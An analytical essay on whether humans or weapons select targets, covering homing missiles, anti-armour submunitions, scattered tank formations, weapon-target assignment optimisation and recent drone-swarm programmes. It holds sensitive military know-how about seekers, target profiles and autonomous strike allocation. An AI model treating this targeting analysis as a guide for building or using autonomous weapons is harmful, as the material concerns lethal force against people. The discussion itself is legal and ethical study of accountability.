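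On the usual British account, the pilots had fired at the frigate *Ambuscade*. Its crew launched chaff, clouds of reflective material that produce false radar echoes. The chaff drew the missiles away from the frigate, and they locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned container ship carrying helicopters and supplies. The container ship had no decoys. The attack killed twelve people, and the ship later sank.

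If this account is right, neither pilot had picked out the *Atlantic Conveyor*, and the missiles' seekers determined which ship they hit. One could just as naturally say that the missiles missed, because a British crew had decoyed them. The US definitions fit this second description better. The Department of Defense lists decoys among the causes of a weapon "failure", and it defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

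The Argentine side's intention is less clear. They wanted to sink an aircraft carrier, but they would probably have been glad to hit any large ship in the group. The missiles hit the wrong ship if the target was a carrier, but if the target was the British group, they hit one of its ships and nothing went wrong from the Argentine point of view. People may not settle such questions before they fire, especially when they can see only a few marks on a radar screen.

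The pilots may instead have fired at an echo from the *Atlantic Conveyor* itself, mistaking the container ship for a carrier. In that case, the missiles hit the target the pilots had selected, although the damage was the same either way.

A hit can therefore be both a machine selection and an error. An error is a result that differs from what somebody wanted, while selection, in the everyday sense that Sari starts from, is about how one object came to be preferred to others. For classifying the weapon, it seems more useful to ask whether its users had good reason to expect it to hit what they chose. A missile that goes astray once because of a decoy has malfunctioned. But if a crew fires at one of ten ships that the seeker cannot tell apart, the missile will most likely hit one of the other nine, so such a hit can hardly count as a malfunction.

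### The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile

A seeker that could recognise a carrier might have ignored the *Atlantic Conveyor*. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which Lockheed Martin builds for the US armed forces, has a seeker of roughly this kind. It can detect ships' radio signals and uses an infrared camera to examine the ships as the missile approaches. The missile's published range is more than 200 nautical miles. In the time it takes to fly 200 nautical miles, a 30-knot ship could move anywhere within an area of about 490 square nautical miles.

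In a test off California in August 2013, a B-1 bomber launched one of the missiles at an unmanned target ship. The missile switched to autonomous guidance about halfway through its flight and hit the ship. John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in November 2014 that the missile itself had decided which of three ships to attack. Within two weeks, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, published an article on missiles and human control. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) cites both articles in its discussion of existing weapons that activists had called "precursors" to autonomous ones.

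Markoff's description could fit three different orders:

- The crew chose one of the ships and gave the missile a profile that only that ship matched. The missile then recognised a target that a person had selected.
- The crew chose the three ships as a group and let the missile attack any of them. The US rule would still count this as human selection.
- The crew described a kind of ship and let the missile attack whatever matched. Under the US rule, the missile selected the target.

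An observer watching the test could not have told which order the crew had given. The missile's semi-autonomous classification implies that the Pentagon intended only the first two orders. The missile may still have been capable of carrying out the third, which was much of what worried Gubrud.

The Department of Defense directive then in force, issued in 2012, was unclear about whether a munition could select a target. It applied to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon required an operator to have selected the target. The drafters may have meant that a munition picks out a target that a person has already chosen, but critics could reasonably take "independently select" to mean that the munition itself chooses the target.

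Scharre and Horowitz again object to definitions that would cover a large share of existing weapons. That is a good reason to exclude Harpoon, but a weaker reason to exclude LRASM, which was still in development in 2015 and whose disputed feature was new.

LRASM's seeker makes a difference because only other ships that match its profile matter. Suppose the sea contains one other ship per 100 square nautical miles, and one in fifty of those ships would match. A circle of 490 square nautical miles would contain about five other ships on average. The chance that it contained no other ships would be below 1%, but the chance that it contained no other matching ships would be about 91%. A narrow enough profile can therefore keep the captain's choice specific even when the search area is large and busy.

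Relying on a target profile raises two difficulties. Sister ships look alike, so a profile may identify only a class of destroyer when the captain has chosen one ship in it. The captain's choice also comes to depend on how well the software recognises ships. A short-range Harpoon fired in an empty sea hits the right ship mainly because the crew knows where that ship is. With LRASM at 200 nautical miles, hitting the right ship depends much more on the seeker, even if the captain's order is exactly the same.

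### Whether the choice is as specific as the order

Scharre holds that a homing missile of this type carries out a person's choice, which explains why hitting another ship counts as a miss. This view also fits long-standing practice. The US Navy's Fido torpedo, which Work describes as the first mass-produced American weapon of this general kind, was already homing on the sound of German submarines in 1943.

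The opposing view is that the human's choice is only as specific as the search area allows. Sari accepts that a missile sent after a particular target does not select it, but notes that this gradually changes as users give the seeker more freedom. A missile that may lock on to any member of a target class within a search area does part of the selecting itself. Work follows the Pentagon's classification, but writes that American forces have long trusted weapons to select and engage targets for them in the last stage of an attack.

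Scharre is right that the operator's choice determines which ship is the correct target. But intending to hit one ship does not make the choice specific if the missile cannot distinguish that ship from others in its field of view. An operator who fires a simple radar-guided missile into a crowded anchorage, hoping to hit a particular ship, has not selected that ship in any sense that protects the others. Scharre's account allows for this, since it relies on procedures that keep other targets out of the seeker's field of view.

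A defensible test would be whether the crew had good evidence, at launch, that the chosen ship would be in the search area and that nothing else there would match the profile. This is close to the 2025 US paper's account, but it requires evidence for the operator's expectation. It also means judging the launch by what the crew knew and could have found out. If a ferry strays into the area without warning and the missile hits it, the hit is an error. If the crew knew that ferries crossed the area every ten minutes and fired anyway, they left the choice of ship to the missile, even if it happened to hit the destroyer.

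The evidence will rarely make it certain that only the chosen ship will match, so someone has to decide how high the probability must be. A 95% chance seems enough to say that a person selected the ship, and a 10% chance does not, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them. The US directive does not give a figure. Requiring crews to estimate the probability before launch would at least make them consider what else might be in the search area, though in wartime the estimate would often be crude.

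## Munitions that pick out vehicles within a formation a human chose

A commander who wants to stop a tank column has to hit many vehicles at about the same time, before the rest can drive off. Two-stage weapons do this with a carrier, such as a missile or a bomb casing, that flies to the column and releases submunitions, smaller munitions that each find and attack a vehicle. A person chooses the column, but no person decides which vehicle each submunition will hit.

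### How the submunitions share out a column

In 1984 the US Army began developing the Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition (BAT) for use against moving tanks more than 100 kilometres away. Each missile would carry 13 BATs, according to GAO's *Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition* (1997), an audit for the US Congress.

After release, a BAT slows down, unfolds its wings and glides towards the sound of tank engines. According to FAS's *ATACMS Block II/ Brilliant Anti-armor Technology (BAT)*, each BAT searches its own segment of the formation and picks one vehicle there, so that they do not all dive at the same tank. An infrared seeker guides the last part of the descent.

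In a test in New Mexico in August 2000, soldiers fired a missile that flew 75 miles and released 13 Brilliant Anti-Tank (BAT) submunitions over 21 moving, remotely controlled targets. Lockheed Martin reported in *Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) Block II Missile Successfully Completes Developmental Test* (2000) that seven BATs hit. The soldiers had aimed at all 21 vehicles and did not choose which of them the BATs would hit. The Army never fielded this version of the missile, although manufacturers had built more than 1,100 of the submunitions, according to DARPA's *Brilliant Anti-Tank Munition*.

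The US Air Force used a weapon of this kind, the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, in Iraq in 2003. Its bomb casing has a tail kit that corrects for wind. According to Jenzen-Jones of Armament Research Services, half of the casings should arrive within 26 metres of the aim point. Each casing holds ten canisters, and each canister holds four disc-shaped warheads called skeets, 40 in all.

A small rocket spins each canister and throws out its skeets. Each skeet scans the ground as it falls, using a laser to detect a vehicle's shape and an infrared sensor to detect its heat. If it finds a match, it fires a copper slug downwards and a ring of fragments outwards. Otherwise it explodes above the ground or at a preset time.

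The 40 skeets cover about 1,200 by 500 feet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*. Work gives 1,500 by 500 feet. He also says a higher release extends the area to 15 acres, which cannot be right because 1,500 by 500 feet is already about 17 acres. Either way, the area is roughly eight to ten football pitches.

A salvo of ordinary missiles can work much the same way. According to Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*, two British Tornado jets fired 24 Brimstone missiles at armoured vehicles near Sebha in Libya on 15 September 2011. Until then, the Royal Air Force had fired Brimstones in combat one at a time with laser guidance, which requires someone to mark the chosen vehicle with a beam. In the salvo, each missile used its own radar to home in on a separate vehicle.

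The British government's news story *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) describes the target as a "large concentration" of armoured vehicles that NATO had located. Observers saw seven or eight of them burning, and officials thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged others. The government did not say whether the vehicles were in a column or how the crews kept several missiles from attacking the same one.

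### The case that a human selected the target

Work classes two-stage munitions as semi-autonomous because they attack "specific groups of concentrated targets" that an operator has chosen. Work acknowledges that some readers disagree, since the operator never selected the individual tanks, but replies that the Pentagon's definition expressly allows an operator to select a group. Once a person has approved an attack on the group, the weapon may destroy any member of it without further approval.

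This is clearly a correct reading of US policy, but that doesn't show the policy is a good one. Work offers a practical argument for it. Skeets attack within seconds of their release, so if a person had to permit or abort each attack, a single bomb would need 40 operators, a requirement nobody imposes even on unguided weapons.

The figure of 40 is the number of skeets, not vehicles. An officer studying a column before the bomb's release might have only six tanks to check, which one person could do. Work's argument therefore shows that supervising every submunition in flight is impractical, but not that checking each vehicle beforehand is.

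The comparison with unguided weapons is more persuasive. A commander could have shelled the same stretch of road. The shells would have hit some tanks and missed others by chance, and nobody would say that the shells selected their targets. If the commander may lawfully destroy the whole column, it is hard to see why using sensors to determine which tanks are hit would be worse than leaving it to chance. The skeets will probably also do less damage than shells to whatever lies between the vehicles.

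This comparison holds only if it makes no moral or legal difference which member of the group the weapon hits, a premise Work does not state. Often it makes no difference. Six tanks from one enemy company on an empty road are all military objectives, and a gunner who fires at the nearest has not judged that its crew deserves to be hit more than the others.

But suppose the last tank is passing a school while the other five are in open country. Sari points to a rule in the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (which the United States has not ratified) that if several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. So it matters here which tank the weapon hits. A bomber crew could place the CBU-105's rectangle to exclude the school, but the crew of a distant missile launcher would have less control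 over where a gliding BAT ends up.

### The vehicle that nobody judged

One argument against calling this human selection is that which tank the weapon hits determines which crew dies, and no person makes that decision. Gubrud wants an accountable operator to make any choice between possible targets, and would also forbid autonomous systems from prioritising targets according to the situation. BATs fail the first requirement because they divide the vehicles among themselves while out of contact with any operator.

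Lewis reported in *Flight International* that Quandt, an official at BAT's manufacturer, Northrop, called it "a new class of totally autonomous weapons". Quandt was presumably describing what BAT does after release, whereas the Pentagon's later category depends on what a person did before launch. The current directive is no clearer on this point than the 2012 version, since it applies to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection".

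How much the weapon selects depends partly on the number of submunitions relative to vehicles. Thirteen BATs cannot destroy 21 vehicles, so some crews will survive because of what the sensors detected. Forty skeets over six tanks may well hit all six, which would destroy the whole column as the officer ordered and leave hardly any selection to the weapon.

Using more submunitions also raises the risk of hitting a civilian vehicle in the formation. Suppose one of the 21 vehicles in a column is a civilian lorry and the sensors cannot distinguish it from the rest. A weapon that hits one vehicle at random will hit the lorry about 5% of the time. One that hits seven different vehicles will hit it a third of the time, and one that destroys the whole column is certain to. If there are two such lorries, seven random hits will include at least one of them about 57% of the time. A commander who approves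 vehicles as a group therefore needs to be more confident about each of them than a commander who means to hit only one.

If an officer has tanks in mind but the weapon's sensors respond to anything with a hot engine and roughly the right shape, the group of vehicles the officer chose differs from the group the weapon can attack. The officer might answer that the lorry was never part of the target, but the two groups would still differ.

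Sensors are even worse at recognising surrender. A crew that wants to give up may stop, switch off the engine and climb out with their hands raised. The tank's shape has not changed, so a skeet could still fire at it, and the fragments could kill the people standing beside it. The first version of BAT might have spared some of these crews by accident, because it found vehicles by the sound of their engines. According to GAO, the Army planned an improved version that could also attack cold, stationary armour. This made military sense, but it would have removed that protection.

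A pilot who looks at each vehicle has a chance of noticing a white flag, though the pilot can also miss it, especially from several kilometres up. With submunitions, that chance ends when the carrier releases them, or earlier if nobody is watching the column while the carrier is on its way.

### What makes several vehicles one group

Whether the lorry belongs to the group depends on what defines the group. The vehicles might be grouped by location, time, military unit or activity. While a company of tanks drives along a road, these criteria usually pick out the same vehicles, so the commander doesn't need to say which one the order depends on until the column changes and they pick out different vehicles.

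Place and time are the easiest limits to give a weapon, because it needs only coordinates and a clock. "Every vehicle on this stretch of road in the next minute" defines a group exactly, but that group includes any lorry there and excludes any tank that turns off the road.

Defining the formation by unit membership excludes the lorry and includes each of the company's tanks wherever it goes. But that also includes the company's seventh tank, which is under repair 50 kilometres away and which the commander has never seen. Unit membership is also nearly useless to a seeker, because tanks from two companies can look and sound the same.

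Defining the group by its function probably comes closest to the commander's reason for attacking. The group might be the vehicles advancing on a certain bridge, including the lorries carrying ammunition for the tanks. But a tank that breaks down or turns back is no longer part of that group, and people outside it might not notice the change.

The Pentagon's example of "a particular formation of enemy tanks" is ambiguous because "formation" can mean either an arrangement of vehicles, which ends when they disperse, or a military unit, which still exists after they do.

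This hardly matters for the CBU-105, because the place and time of the attack almost entirely determine which vehicles it can hit. Six tanks driving 50 metres apart form a column about 250 metres long, which fits inside the 366 metres that the skeets cover, and the tanks cannot go far in the few seconds before the skeets strike.

The answer matters much more for BAT. According to FAS, its wide search allows for errors in the target's reported position, the column's movement and delay between the decision and the shot, so the missile needs no updates in flight. The designers thus gave the crew the advantage of not needing to know exactly where the column is. But a wider search also weakens the grounds for saying that whatever the BAT finds was part of that column.

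### The formation that scattered

In an example Noah Tan gives in Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance found it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have separated to look for cover, so the group the brigade chose may no longer exist. Tan suggests that searching for the tanks individually would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice, even if the search stays within the area the brigade assigned.

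Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft saw six tanks that can average 30 kilometres an hour. By the time the brigade launches the drones, each tank could be up to 10 kilometres from where the aircraft saw it. That is a circle of about 314 square kilometres, roughly 5,000 times the area one CBU-105 covers, and it grows while the drones are in flight. Tanks looking for cover would probably stop much sooner, but even a far smaller area could contain other vehicles.

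Suppose a commander chooses a formation of six tanks on a road, and a drone later finds one of them alone in a wood. The tank is still a member of the formation if the commander chose those six particular tanks, wherever they go, but not if the commander chose a column on a road, because that column no longer exists. The commander may never have considered the difference, since both descriptions fit the same vehicles at the time.

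The first reading seems closer to what most commanders would mean. They want to destroy the tanks, and they would think the order still applied to tanks that had left the road. But this reading helps only if the drone can identify the tank in the wood as one of the six.

If nobody has followed the tanks, the swarm probably cannot pick out the six that the human chose. Suppose all six are still in the area, along with two others of the same model that were never in the formation. A tank found at random has a 75% chance of being one of the six. If the swarm destroys six of the eight at random, the chance that it gets exactly the right six is only one in 28. If there are six outside tanks instead of two, even the first tank it finds has only a 50% chance of being from the formation.

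If the brigade is also willing to destroy enemy tanks outside the chosen formation, its order has become "hit any tank in this area", which the US rule does not count as a choice of a specific group, even though those tanks may well be lawful targets. A tank outside the formation might also be one that friendly troops have captured. The person who approved the attack had no opportunity to find out, because that tank was not in the reconnaissance pictures.

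Even a tank that certainly belongs to the group may be somewhere the commander would not have agreed to attack. The commander approved a strike on tanks in the open, but good cover is often in a farmyard or a street. Identifying the tank does not establish who lives in the house beside it.

Tan also thinks it is unclear whether anyone could hold the commander responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war. Work partly answers this by arguing that people must take responsibility for any significant uncertainty in a step they leave to the weapon. A commander who knows that tanks scatter and launches anyway is responsible for that decision. Criminal liability is harder to prove, because a court would usually also have to establish what the commander knew or intended.

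### When a group is bounded enough

Four conditions would make it reasonable to say that a person who chose a group had selected whichever member the weapon hits:

- When approving the attack, the person could have listed the members.
- The person had good grounds for attacking every one of them.
- When the weapon strikes, there is good evidence that the vehicle is on that list.
- The circumstances that made the attack acceptable still hold at that moment.

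The table applies them to three versions of Tan's example.

| Condition | Tanks still in column | Tanks scattered, with a scout drone following each | Tanks scattered, with nobody following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members could be listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grounds for attacking each | Yes, if the pictures showed each vehicle clearly | Yes, on the same basis | Yes, on the same basis |
| Evidence of membership | Yes, unless other vehicles have joined | Yes | No, unless no other tank could be there |
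| Circumstances still hold | Probably | Only if someone checks each hiding place | Unknown |

The third condition matters most for deciding who selected the target. It can be met even if the vehicles split up and no person watches every hit. If a desert contained only those six tanks and the brigade had good reason to know it, the swarm could hunt them separately and still be carrying out the brigade's choice. In a contested area with armour from several units, the brigade would need to track the tanks from the first sighting.

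A commander who orders a strike on a tank has selected that tank even if a bus then parks beside it, and has arguably selected it wherever it goes. The fourth condition could therefore be read as concerning whether an attack is lawful rather than whether a person selected the target. But the commander approved an attack in certain circumstances, and citing that approval for an attack in quite different ones would be misleading. Delegates in Geneva have made proposals on timing and circumstances that are relevant to this problem.

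Armed forces may also object that these conditions reward the enemy for scattering, which tank crews can easily do. But the conditions would still allow an attack on the scattered tanks. The brigade could have an operator select them again, one by one, using the drones' cameras. It could also send a weapon to search for tanks without an operator, if the weapon had been through the review for autonomous weapons.

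A swarm that has lost its radio link is a harder case. The 2012 rule on lost links, which the Department of Defense later dropped, would help little if the drones cannot tell the six tanks from the other two. Work notes that the 2012 directive also required weapons that could not finish an engagement within the intended time to end it or ask an operator before continuing. A similar rule for groups would have the drones break off, or ask for instructions if they can, when they can no longer tell which tanks the commander chose.

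## Software that assigns weapons among targets a human has approved

Suppose an operator finds the six scattered tanks again through the drones' cameras and approves an attack on each one. The operator has then chosen every tank the swarm may hit. But if only four drones are left and each can destroy at most one tank, at least two tanks will survive, and the swarm's software may determine which ones.

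### The assignment problem

Weapon-target assignment means deciding which of several weapons to use against which of several targets. It became a mathematical problem in the 1950s. Merrill Flood presented an early model at a Princeton conference in March 1957, according to *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*, a letter to the journal *Operations Research*. In *A Target-Assignment Problem*, Manne (1958) then found a simpler approximation that existing methods could solve.

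Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the textbook form. The best plan minimises the total value of the targets that can be expected to survive:

Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

Here Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of those weapons the plan sends. Multiplying the chances of a miss gives the chance that the target survives. For example, two missiles that each have a 0.7 chance of destroying a target leave it a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of survival. The formula multiplies each target's chance of survival by its value and adds up the results. The plan can't use more weapons than there are, and a target assigned none is not attacked, as *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) points out.

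Assigning weapons to targets is hard because the value of each shot depends on the others. A second missile fired at the same target helps only if the first one misses, so a planner cannot choose the best target for each missile separately. There are about 10²⁶ ways to send 20 different weapons to 20 targets, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need more than three billion years. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which roughly means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case.

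In practice, good methods can find a plan without checking most of the possible ones. Ahuja and colleagues found the best plan for cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and within seconds found nearly the best plan for cases with up to 200 of each. The problem is much easier when the weapons are identical, because a planner can assign them one at a time, sending each to the target where it adds the most expected damage.

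A nearly optimal plan is good enough for most military purposes, but two programs given the same targets and the same values could leave out different targets merely because they use different shortcuts. It is then hard to name any person who chose which target to leave out.

### Three targets and two missiles

Suppose a commander has approved three targets worth 10, 6 and 4, and each missile has a 0.7 chance of destroying the target it attacks. The table shows the expected value destroyed by two missiles, first with these values and then with the third target's value raised to 7.

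| Plan | Third target worth 4 | Third target worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One missile each at the first and second | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| One missile each at the first and third | 9.8 | 11.9 |
| One missile each at the second and third | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| Both missiles at the first | 9.1 | 9.1 |

With the original values, the best plan strikes the first two targets and spares the third. If the third target's value rises to 7, the best plan spares the second instead, although nothing about the second has changed.

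With three missiles and the original values, the best plan sends one to each target, for an expected value of 14. The software still decides which missile goes to which target, but that hardly matters if the missiles are identical. The software therefore chooses between approved targets only when there are too few weapons for all of them.

But missiles can be scarce even when there are as many of them as targets. If the third target is worth only 2, it is better to send two of the three missiles to the first target (13.3) than one to each (12.6). The third target is then attacked only if there is a fourth missile. The same thing happens with the original values if each missile has only a 0.5 chance of a kill, because a second shot at the first target is then worth more than a shot at the third.

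Cost, like scarcity, can lead the software to leave an approved target alone. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, add the cost of the weapons to the surviving value and minimise the total. A missile fired at the target worth 4 destroys 2.8 of that value on average, so if a missile costs 3 on the same scale, the software will not fire at that target however many missiles there are.

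### Who sets the numbers

The person who raised the third target's value from 4 to 7 spared the second target, perhaps without thinking about it. That person might be the commander who approved the list, an analyst, or a programmer who years earlier wrote a default table ranking radars above lorries. An engineer who revises the missile's kill probability can also change which targets are hit. All of these people share in the choice, but only the commander approved an attack.

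The values matter even more when there is no central computer. In the method that Mammadov and colleagues propose, each drone or other platform has information only about its own weapons and the targets it can observe. It calculates how much each possible shot would add to the expected damage and bids for a target. The platforms pass bids to their neighbours, resolve conflicts and repeat these steps until they agree on a plan. At the start, they all share only an identity number and a value for each target. A commander who wants to influence the result without approving each shot would have to do so mainly by setting the target list and the values.

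The textbook formula leaves out harm to civilians. Mammadov and colleagues write that better assignment minimises collateral damage, but their formula counts only surviving targets and weapon costs. A planner could add another term or, more crudely, lower the value of a target near a school. In the example, taking 3 points off the second target's value would be enough to send two missiles to the first and third targets. Somebody has to decide on that deduction. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, which concerns the choice between similar military objectives, gives attackers a legal reason to consider it.

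Some newer methods may make the values harder to find. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to assign interceptors to incoming threats as a battle develops. An investigator could change one value in the textbook formula and see whether the plan changed, but would probably find it harder to establish why a language model had prioritized one target over another.

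### Golden Horde

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested assigning weapons to targets in flight. Engineers fitted Small Diameter Bombs, which are guided glide bombs, with radios, a processor and a seeker that homes on GPS jammers. Before a flight, a mission planner loaded rules of engagement that set out what the bombs could and could not do. The bombs also carried a "playbook" of approved group behaviours and could switch each one on or off when certain conditions arose.

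On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of the bombs. They made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer, but it was not the highest-priority target under the preloaded rules. The bombs then identified the two highest-priority targets. They hit neither, because someone had loaded the wrong software and the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system. Both bombs fell on a fail-safe location, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

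The failure came after the bombs had selected their targets. Two bombs with a serious fault still came down somewhere suitable because a fallback had been set beforehand.

Four bombs flew in the second test, on 19 February 2021. AFRL (2021) reported that they identified a "pop-up" target, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. In the third test, on 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs. According to AFRL's account, a ground station sent them a new high-priority target during the flight, and two of the bombs made a synchronised attack on one location. The Air Force did not plan to put the technology into service on this bomb, and the programme moved on to simulation.

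The bombs could thus change which target each attacked and when, but the rules and the playbook stayed fixed. The weapon's classification depends on whether the list of targets also stayed fixed, which is less clear.

AFRL has given two reasons for calling the bombs semi-autonomous. In its fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum*, AFRL wrote that they engage only targets or specific target groups that a human operator selected during mission planning. This closely follows the Pentagon's definition. In its report on the first test, AFRL wrote instead that such weapons are semi-autonomous because they obey predefined rules and carry out only approved plays.

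The second reason isn't enough, because a weapon that attacks any radar it finds could also follow strict rules. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that soldiers and scientists in a British experiment with drone swarms compared these rules to a soldier's orders. The comparison is good, but a soldier who obeys every order may still have to pick the targets.

The two reasons could lead to different conclusions about the pop-up target. If the planner had listed a particular jammer and the bombs only detected when it switched on, a person had selected it. But at least under the 2023 definitions, the bombs selected it if their rules specified only the kind of jammer to attack. AFRL's published account is consistent with either case.

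### Swarms in 2025 and 2026

Most public information about newer swarms comes from the companies that sell them, which have reasons to emphasise both how much the drones can do alone and how firmly people remain in charge.

Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer to attack Russian soldiers and equipment. A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets a target zone and orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report. The software then determines when each bomber acts, based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs.

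This is almost purely assignment, because there is one target and all that remains to be decided is which drone attacks it. But Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes a more ambiguous passage from the *Journal*'s report, in which an operator gives the drones a zone to search for an enemy position "and the command to engage when it is spotted". An operator who gives that command after seeing the position has selected it, but one who gives it beforehand has approved only a kind of target and a place.

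Auterion, a German-American company, markets a swarm system called Nemyx. *Auterion Announces New Drone Swarm Strike AI* (McNabb, 2025) describes a company video in which the drones attack two tanks at once. The operator left much less to the software in a 2026 demonstration on a Maryland farm, according to a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson that InternetUA summarised in August 2026. He zoomed in on a tank, marked five patches of the image and pressed a button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each to its own patch. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Manson that a human commander currently checks every target that the AI finds and chooses, but that the technology can already work without this check.

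Shield AI, an American company, is putting its Hivemind software on LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone. The company says Hivemind will let the drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", while one person commands the swarm, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* reports that humans will keep control of any decision to strike. The two accounts are consistent if "act" means flying, searching and dividing up the work. The company planned to demonstrate ten or more drones under one operator in autumn 2026.

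In a test in Oklahoma, Hivemind reportedly changed the courses of several attack drones in flight and redistributed targets among them without human intervention, while a larger, slower drone relayed messages between them and the ground. This account comes from a June 2026 InternetUA story that draws on other news sites. The story does not explain how the targets got onto the list, so the test is evidence that the software can reassign listed targets, but not that it can choose the initial targets itself.

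The Pentagon wants more software of this kind. In its solicitation for Swarm Forge, a programme to test and buy drone swarms, it asks for AI agents that can assign roles among the drones with "minimal operator intervention" but under "meaningful human command", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). Both requirements can be met only if people exercise command mostly through decisions they make before the swarm starts dividing up its targets, or through a few important decisions afterwards.

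### Whether approving every target is enough

Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe the usual division of labour as developers of Swarmer's systems see it. Software works out which drone is best placed to continue the mission, and the operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. On this view, approving the target counts as selecting it, and everything else is allocation. The US directive is consistent with this view, since it lets a semi-autonomous weapon prioritise the targets an operator has selected. Norway holds that several separate named targets are not one group, but under the US directive they could still qualify as individual targets.

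Others could say that a target is selected only when a person or software commits a weapon to it. If a pilot with two bombs and three approved targets bombs the first two, most people would say that the pilot chose them. It would be odd not to call it a choice when software does the same. The software's choice is also selection in Sari's everyday sense of choosing between alternatives.

The pilot comparison is less persuasive when every number is fixed before launch. A commander who approves values of 10, 6 and 4 and knows that there are two missiles can work out which target will be spared, so the software does little more than arithmetic. But if the weapons update their estimates in flight, or some of them are shot down, nobody can know the plan in advance, and the commander has approved a method for choosing among the targets rather than the choice itself.

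If a person has approved all three targets, it often doesn't matter that software decides which weapon strikes which target. If each target is a remote radar station and the commander would be equally content to destroy any of them, the software cannot choose one the commander did not want hit. Requiring a person to approve every change of plan would make a swarm much less useful when its communications are jammed, with little benefit.

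The software's assignment of weapons matters more when approving each target does not mean approving every combination. Suppose a commander approves attacks on two bridges but intends to destroy only the one that is easier to reach and keep the other for an advance the next day. The textbook formula adds up the targets' values separately, so software that uses it will recommend destroying both if there are enough missiles. Programmers can add a rule against this, but only if somebody tells them that the commander wanted only one bridge destroyed.

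The time between approval and attack also matters, as it did for the tanks that scattered. If the software chooses both the target and the time of attack, it may act on an approval that the commander would no longer give.

Approving each target therefore seems to be enough if the person has considered each one individually and would accept any combination and order of attacks that the software could produce while the approval lasts. A commander can test this before launch by having the software generate the most extreme plans it could produce, as well as the one it ranks highest. If any of those plans is unacceptable, the commander still has a choice to make and should not leave it to the software.

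### Moving on after a kill

In the dynamic version of the assignment problem, some weapons attack, a person or a machine assesses the result, and the remaining weapons get new targets. In the earlier example of three missiles and three targets worth 10, 6 and 4, the best plan with fixed targets sends one missile to each and destroys an expected value of 14. If the third missile instead waits until the others have attacked the first two targets, then goes to the most valuable target still standing, the expected value destroyed rises to about 15.6.

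The last missile attacks the third target only if both earlier missiles succeed, which happens 49% of the time. It returns to the first target 30% of the time and to the second 21% of the time. Weapons that can retarget may therefore have to choose between approved targets even when there is a missile for each.

Researchers deliberately build in this flexibility. In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026), which concerns drones that intercept other drones, the first assignment is only an initial guess, and some attackers may have no interceptor assigned. This seems hard to object to when the targets are uncrewed drones, but when they are crewed vehicles, a change of assignment can determine who dies.

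What the software attacks next depends on whether it correctly detects that a target is destroyed. Swarmer's drones keep attacking a target until they detect this. The software can get this wrong because a disabled tank can look intact and smoke can hide a working one. If it wrongly counts a tank as destroyed, it may send the next drone to a target it would otherwise have spared. If it wrongly counts the tank as working, it may attack again while the crew are climbing out or medics are helping them.

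The original approval covers the second attack only weakly, because the operator agreed to destroy a tank but probably didn't consider what the scene would look like after the first hit. An operator with a video link can look again before the next drone attacks. Without a link, limiting the number of repeat attacks in advance would be safer, even though some damaged tanks would escape.

### Targets added in flight

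A target list that a commander approved before launch may be out of date by the time the weapons arrive, so armed forces want to be able to add to it. The message sent from the ground in the third Golden Horde test shows one way to do so. If the sender chose a particular target, that choice was as much a human selection as one made before take-off, even though the bombs were already in the air.

But the message itself doesn't show that a person made that choice. Software could detect an object, label it as a launcher and send its coordinates to the bombs in the same format, and the bombs would respond the same way. A record of who approved each addition would be more informative than a record of where the message came from.

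Drones can also propose additional targets. In a Swarm Forge trial in June 2026, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the operating area. Human commanders rejected those targets. A defence official told Bloomberg that the software had probably fallen back on earlier training with white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

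The trial is good evidence that approving targets one by one can catch errors that limits on area and target type do not prevent. The drones had an operating area and were supposed to recognise civilian vehicles, but neither safeguard stopped the mistaken proposals. However, the commanders in the trial were presumably attentive and had few targets to consider. They might have missed the same mistake if it had been the fortieth proposal in an hour.

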